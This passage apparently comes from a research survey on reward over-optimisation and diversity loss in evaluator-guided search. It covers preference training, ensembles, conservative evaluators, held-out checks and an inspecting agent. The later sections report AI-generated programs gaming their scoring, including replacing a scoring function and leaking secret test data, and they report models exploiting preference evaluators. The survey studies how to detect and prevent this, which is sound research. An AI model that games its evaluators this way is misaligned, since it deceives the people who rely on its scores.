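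A request for a metaphor about time illustrates the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues reported two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original responses by content, 90.2 percent used a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving. The rest used many rarer comparisons. This corrects the two-cluster description, but the answers still showed little variety. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

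Each model's answers seem to resemble one another in newer generations too. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them newer, and again found an average similarity of about 0.8. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the models' answers about time. Whether people would give more varied answers is unknown, because the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers ran a small online pilot with paid volunteers, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

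Jiang and colleagues also tested preference models and language-model judges as evaluators, comparing their scores with the average of 25 people's ratings for each of 750 answers. The scores matched the averages less closely for answers that people considered similar in quality, and for answers they disagreed about. Any evaluator will correlate poorly with ratings that barely differ, which explains some of the first drop. The drop still matters to a search, because if people like five stories equally and the evaluator consistently scores one of them higher, the search will keep producing that one.

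### Does preference training cause it?

Preference training is a likely cause of narrowing. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour text to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. An evaluator that learned their preferences perfectly would therefore still favour conventional work, and more data would not remove the bias.

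In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, a family of language models whose makers released a copy after every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each request and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the untuned model's distance.

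| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The biggest loss of variety came before preference training began. Think learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range and lost less at that stage. Preference training then removed a further 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left. So preference training can narrow a model, but in this family it was not the main cause of the narrowing, and its effect depended on the earlier training data. All the models were fairly small, with 7 billion parameters.

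For stories, both Think and Instruct lost about 63 percent of the variety. Sixteen stories went from the equivalent of about seven distinct ones to fewer than three. Yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the untuned model's more than 97 percent of the time. Think's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories became more alike, so counting different words would have shown an increase in variety. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

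Some narrowing happens without any evaluator. In a study by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, one model generated a picture, another described it, and the first generated a new picture from the description, over and over. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the pictures drifted towards generic cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral scenes, whatever the starting prompt. The same pattern appeared with four image generators and four describers, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. Hintze attributes this mostly to the training photographs, which show what people usually take pictures of.

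However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give answers that are more varied than the human data they should match. Whether a model's answers are too varied or too narrow depends on both the model and the dataset, and further training on examples can correct either problem.

### Rewarding variety along with quality

The easiest remedy is to ask for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor requests, such as telling the model to avoid whatever most language models would write, and all five raised the measured variety. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and they did not test whether quality suffered. Karouzos and colleagues doubt that changes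 made when a model is used can be enough. They found that making Think answer without first reasoning did not restore its variety, but they did not try asking for originality.

Training can also reward variety directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the usual goal of maximising average reward. If river and candle metaphors earn the same reward but a model writes river metaphors four times as often, training reinforces them four times as often, and an early lead can grow. Its correction divides each reward by the output's probability, which cancels the advantage of being common.

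Another method, DQO, scores a group of answers together. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) measures the group's variety by the determinant of a table of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

Two stories with a similarity of 0.9 get a variety score of 0.19, while two with a similarity of 0.3 get 0.91. Training rewards this score together with the quality of each answer. On tasks that included story generation, this training substantially increased variety without lowering measured quality.

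Darling, a method from Meta and two universities, uses a trained model to judge which answers differ in meaning rather than just wording. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that on five benchmarks, Darling produced better and more novel answers than training on quality alone. Darling also improved results on problems with checkable solutions, apparently because the model explored more. Training for variety therefore need not reduce quality, at least compared with training that ignores variety.

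These two methods use a trained model to determine what counts as different, whereas Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback keeps stories apart along dimensions that its users choose. A search could exploit that model too, for example by producing two stories that share a plot but that the model rates as very different. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend collecting people's judgements of similarity and checking which automatic measures agree with them.

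## Which safeguards reduce gaming and drift?

Each trained model added to a search is another model the search can exploit. But extra models can also protect against gaming if they make different mistakes, because a picture that scores well through one evaluator's quirk must also score well with evaluators that lack that quirk.

### Several evaluators at once

An ensemble is a group of evaluators that score the same candidates. Suppose five evaluators each give a decent landscape a 3. Four of them give a patch of stripes a 2, but the fifth has a flaw and gives it a 12. Which candidate ranks higher depends on how the search combines the scores.

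| Rule | Landscape | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 3 | −4 |

Averaging the five evaluators' scores lets the stripes win. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevents this, but not if all five evaluators share the flaw, because the stripes then score 12 under all three rules.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules on language models. They trained five small preference models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and used a much larger model in place of human raters. They reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. When the ensemble chose among as many as 12,500 answers, the final true reward was up to about 75 percent higher than with a single evaluator. Averaging still led to over-optimisation,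 but the other two rules did not.

The results were less encouraging with real human labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of evaluators that differed only in the last stage of training with ensembles of evaluators that were pretrained separately. When the evaluators picked the best of several summaries, their choices beat the original model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time with a single evaluator, 87.3 percent with the first kind of ensemble and 90 percent with the second.

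Some gaming got past every evaluator in the ensemble. In one set of human comparisons, about 8 percent of the answers were lists, and people didn't noticeably favour them. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Evaluators trained on the same data share its gaps and often extrapolate across them in the same way.

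Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If each of J evaluators has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

An ensemble of J evaluators with pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. In one test, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand evaluators would be equivalent to only 1.8.

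Afrin and Shihab also prove that the evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. A disagreement penalty does not help in this case, because the evaluators agree. When they compared ways of combining five evaluators on school mathematics, no rule picked reliably better answers than the plain average. This was a weak test, because the model writing the answers got only 3 percent of them right.

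Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one model with three scoring outputs did about as well as three separate models. This reduces the compute needed, but the three outputs share most of a network, so there is little reason to expect them to have different blind spots. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains carry over to the true reward when the ensemble's average is close to that reward. More training runs of the same kind can average out random errors but not errors common to every run.

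Adding an evaluator for a specific known fault may help more. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on both a preference model and an object detector. The combination only partly reduced gaming. Colours were still oversaturated, and objects came out distorted or merged.

The researchers then gave eight existing evaluators pairs of pictures, one distorted and one not. Accuracy ranged from 39 to 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A vision-language model with instructions tuned on about 200 labelled images scored 80 percent. When they added it to the original two evaluators, the pictures' realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.48 to 0.58, but their aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

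*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly combines preference models with checks on content and a penalty for gaming the researchers had observed. Such a penalty can cover only faults that someone has already noticed.

### Staying near known examples

A search can also avoid an evaluator's unknown faults by staying close to the kind of work the evaluator trained on. In reinforcement learning, the usual method is to subtract a penalty from the score of each output y:

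$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of producing y, and π is the trained model's. If training has made a sentence 100 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points, so exploiting a flaw that adds less than that lowers the total score.

Coste and colleagues found that this penalty works well with an ensemble. With a single evaluator, they needed a β of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and this noticeably reduced the true reward. When they used the lowest of five scores or penalised disagreement, a β of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the true reward.

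Designers of proteins and materials often have a fixed set of measured examples and cannot test new ones during the search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the evaluator itself to be pessimistic about unfamiliar designs. During training, they start from known designs and repeatedly change them in whatever direction raises the evaluator's score. The resulting designs are the ones a search would be likely to find, and the evaluator learns to score them lower by minimising

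$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}_{\text{known}}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathrm{E}_{\text{found}}[f(x)] - \mathrm{E}_{\text{known}}[f(x)]\right)$$

The first term fits the score f(x) to the measured value y. The second, weighted by α, lowers the scores of the designs found this way and raises those of the known designs.

Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) restricts the generator without changing the evaluator. It fits a generative model to known designs, draws new ones, and refits the model to those with high predicted values. When refitting, it gives less weight to designs that the first model would rarely have produced. Trabucco and colleagues compared CbAS with other methods on seven tasks, letting each method propose 128 designs and scoring the best one.

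| Method | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Conservative evaluator | 0.985 |
| Average of several ordinary evaluators | 0.852 |
| Lowest of several ordinary evaluators | 0.829 |
| One ordinary evaluator | 0.750 |
| CbAS | 0.699 |

The conservative evaluator's advantage came mainly from the robotics tasks. On one protein task and two DNA tasks, it did about as well as a single ordinary evaluator. CbAS did worst on a task with over 5,000 numbers to set, where it scored 0.141, compared with 1.0 for the best known example. Fitting a good generative model to so many numbers is hard, and staying close to a bad model does not keep the search close to good designs.

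If α is too large, the search cannot leave the known examples. That may be acceptable in protein design, where a small improvement on a known protein is a success. In art, the search is often meant to get away from slight variations on known pictures. A distance penalty is roughly novelty search with the sign reversed. A strict penalty would probably have discarded several ancestors of Picbreeder's skull.

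A partial solution is to penalise departures from the norm only where they are usually mistakes. A search for stories could penalise unusual grammar but not unusual plots. Cully and Demiris similarly got recognisable digits by limiting their robot arm to lines and arcs. However, someone has to decide in advance which departures are mistakes, and some good writing breaks grammar on purpose.

### Asking people again during the search

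If a search has to move into unfamiliar territory, people can judge what it finds there, and the evaluator can learn from their judgments. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again using a larger model in place of people. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, the larger model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new evaluator trained on those choices. Training then restarted from the original language model, using the new evaluator.

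When the evaluator was trained only on labels from the first round, strong optimisation eventually pushed the true reward below zero. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive under equally strong optimisation. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, partly because the last evaluator then had about four times as much data as the first. But evaluators trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so fresh labels helped even without a larger training set. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

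Starting the language model afresh each round also mattered. In a version that carried the trained model from one round into the next, the model over-optimised early and never recovered, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. An evolving population may have the same problem, because candidates bred under a bad evaluator keep their faults after a better one replaces it. Going back to an archive saved before the gaming began would be safer.

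When people change their minds, pooling mixes old labels with new ones that contradict them. This experiment could not show that weakness because the simulated judge's preferences never changed. An evaluator meant to follow changing taste should probably give recent labels more weight, even though it then learns from less data.

Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which asking people to judge the candidates that several evaluators disagreed on worked no better than choosing candidates at random. One likely reason is that evaluators agree on candidates that exploit an error they share, so people never see those candidates.

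Sending the current top scorers makes more sense, because selection concentrates overrated candidates among them. A random sample should go with them, or the evaluator may learn to reject a whole style, as Nguyen and colleagues' classifier partly did after retraining on fooling images. Wolf and colleagues did not compare ways of choosing candidates, so this advice rests more on reasoning about how selection works than on a direct test.

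The number of labels needed depends on their purpose. If people prefer new work to old 60 percent of the time, about 200 independent comparisons will detect the preference about four times in five. Hong and colleagues needed a similar number of labelled images to catch one type of fault. A general preference model needs far more. Gao and colleagues' evaluators learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* trained one of its preference models on about 5 million votes.

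Comparing 200 pairs of pictures takes about 17 minutes at 5 seconds a pair, while the same number of comparisons between 1,000-word stories takes about 27 hours at 8 minutes a pair.

### Selecting less hard

Early stopping means ending the search, or replacing its evaluator, when true quality stops improving. Wolf and colleagues recommend it because over-optimised models are hard to repair, but they did not test it. It requires an outside measure of quality and frequent checks. In the legal-reasoning example, accuracy had fallen sharply by step 45, so checking every 100 steps would have caught the drop too late.

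A search can also accept every candidate above a threshold and choose among them at random or by novelty. The table shows the gains and losses in the examples with normal and heavy-tailed errors, measured by the average true value of the candidate chosen from 1,000.

| Evaluator's errors | Highest scorer | Random pick from the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Heavy-tailed | About 0.4 | About 1.3 |

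The threshold reduces the gain by nearly half when errors are well behaved and roughly triples it when they are not. An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish the two cases, so the threshold serves as insurance against badly behaved errors. Gamed candidates can still pass it, and a search that then selects for novelty will accumulate as many different kinds of them as it can.

Quality-diversity search spreads selection over many cells. If 20,000 pictures are divided evenly among 400 cells, each cell keeps the best of 50 instead of the best of 20,000. If scoring errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, this lowers the average error in a winner's score from about 2.8 to 1.6 standard deviations. A gamed picture in one cell also cannot displace good pictures in the others.

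There is reason to expect less gaming from quality-diversity search, but the experiments do not establish it. When Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, it filled many of its 1,000 categories with fooling images. In Bradley and colleagues' search, readers' ratings stopped rising at the evaluator's highest scores. Readers did rate its texts higher than those from a search that kept only the 100 best, but that small comparison did not measure gaming separately. So far, the evidence shows only that quality-diversity search makes the gamed candidates more varied. A proper test would run both kinds of search with the same evaluator and budget, and have people count the gamed results.

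### Checks that the search never optimises

A held-out evaluator can reveal gaming but does not stop it. *GDRO* (2026) describes an image generator whose reward depended on how well a program could read the text in its pictures. The reward reached 1.0 as the lettering took over the images and other details disappeared. A second evaluator, not used in training, showed that overall quality had fallen. The researchers then combined the two scores to report results more fairly. If a search selected on the combined score, it could exploit the second evaluator too. The same can happen gradually if a team tries many versions of a search and keeps whichever does best on the held-out check.

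The held-out evaluator should also come from different data. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their language models with a larger evaluator trained on the same comparisons, and with a general language model not trained on them. The general model revealed more gaming. Even evaluators with different origins can miss the same flaws, as Hong and colleagues found with distorted pictures.

A single held-out evaluator is weak evidence for creative work, because a second may disagree with it and it may be unclear which to trust. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families. The evaluators' rankings correlated moderately on mathematics (0.42) but negatively on open-ended requests (−0.21).

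A blind human panel is a better check. Its members should come from outside the project and compare new work with old in random order, without knowing which is which. The human comparison in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) falls short because its only annotator was one of the paper's authors. Bradley and colleagues' readers did judge blind, and almost all of the search's lead over simple sampling disappeared in their ratings.

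Panels are too slow to guide a search, and padding or a confident style can mislead people too. A panel may also reject good work because it is unfamiliar, as Monet's early critics did.

### An agent that inspects the candidates

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that evolves programs and checks for gaming during the search. A second AI agent reads each program after it is scored and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring code. Programs it flags cannot become parents, so they do not pass the exploit on.

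The test task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best total found by people was 2.634. Without the inspecting agent, a stronger language model produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The agent flagged 7.8 percent of the stronger model's programs in one setting and 16.6 percent in another, but none of a weaker model's. The researchers did not measure how often the agent was right, so these percentages may differ from the true rates of gaming.

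The researchers' figures do not support their claim that detection improved the stronger model's results. In one setting, the best valid score was 2.63599 with and without detection. In the other, it was lower with detection, at 2.63110. Inspection uses part of the budget, which left less for new programs. Each setting had only two runs. A simple rule that discarded totals above 3 was enough to remove the absurd scores afterwards. Detection would probably matter more on a task where gamed scores look plausible.

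Checks before a run help too. AlphaEvolve has an agent that looks for known loopholes in the scoring code, and Bäuerle and colleagues found that it caught many common ones, though new ones still appeared often during the search. The mathematicians got better results by starting with short trial runs, inspecting the winners and correcting the score before a long run.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prevented some tampering by running candidate programs and the scoring code in separate processes. Before that, one program had replaced a function used in the scoring and scored 200 million. They also had to hide the candidates' printed output, because programs had been printing the secret test data where later candidates could use it.

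Separating the processes protects a learned evaluator from tampering, but does not stop it from overrating a bad story. Gaming is also harder for an inspecting agent to identify in a story than in a program. In a program, the agent can look for code that interferes with the scoring, but a sentimental ending may be there because it raises the score or because it suits the story. Telling the difference requires literary judgement, so the inspector is itself a learned evaluator whose mistakes a search can exploit. It could still send suspicious high-scoring stories to human readers instead of deleting them.
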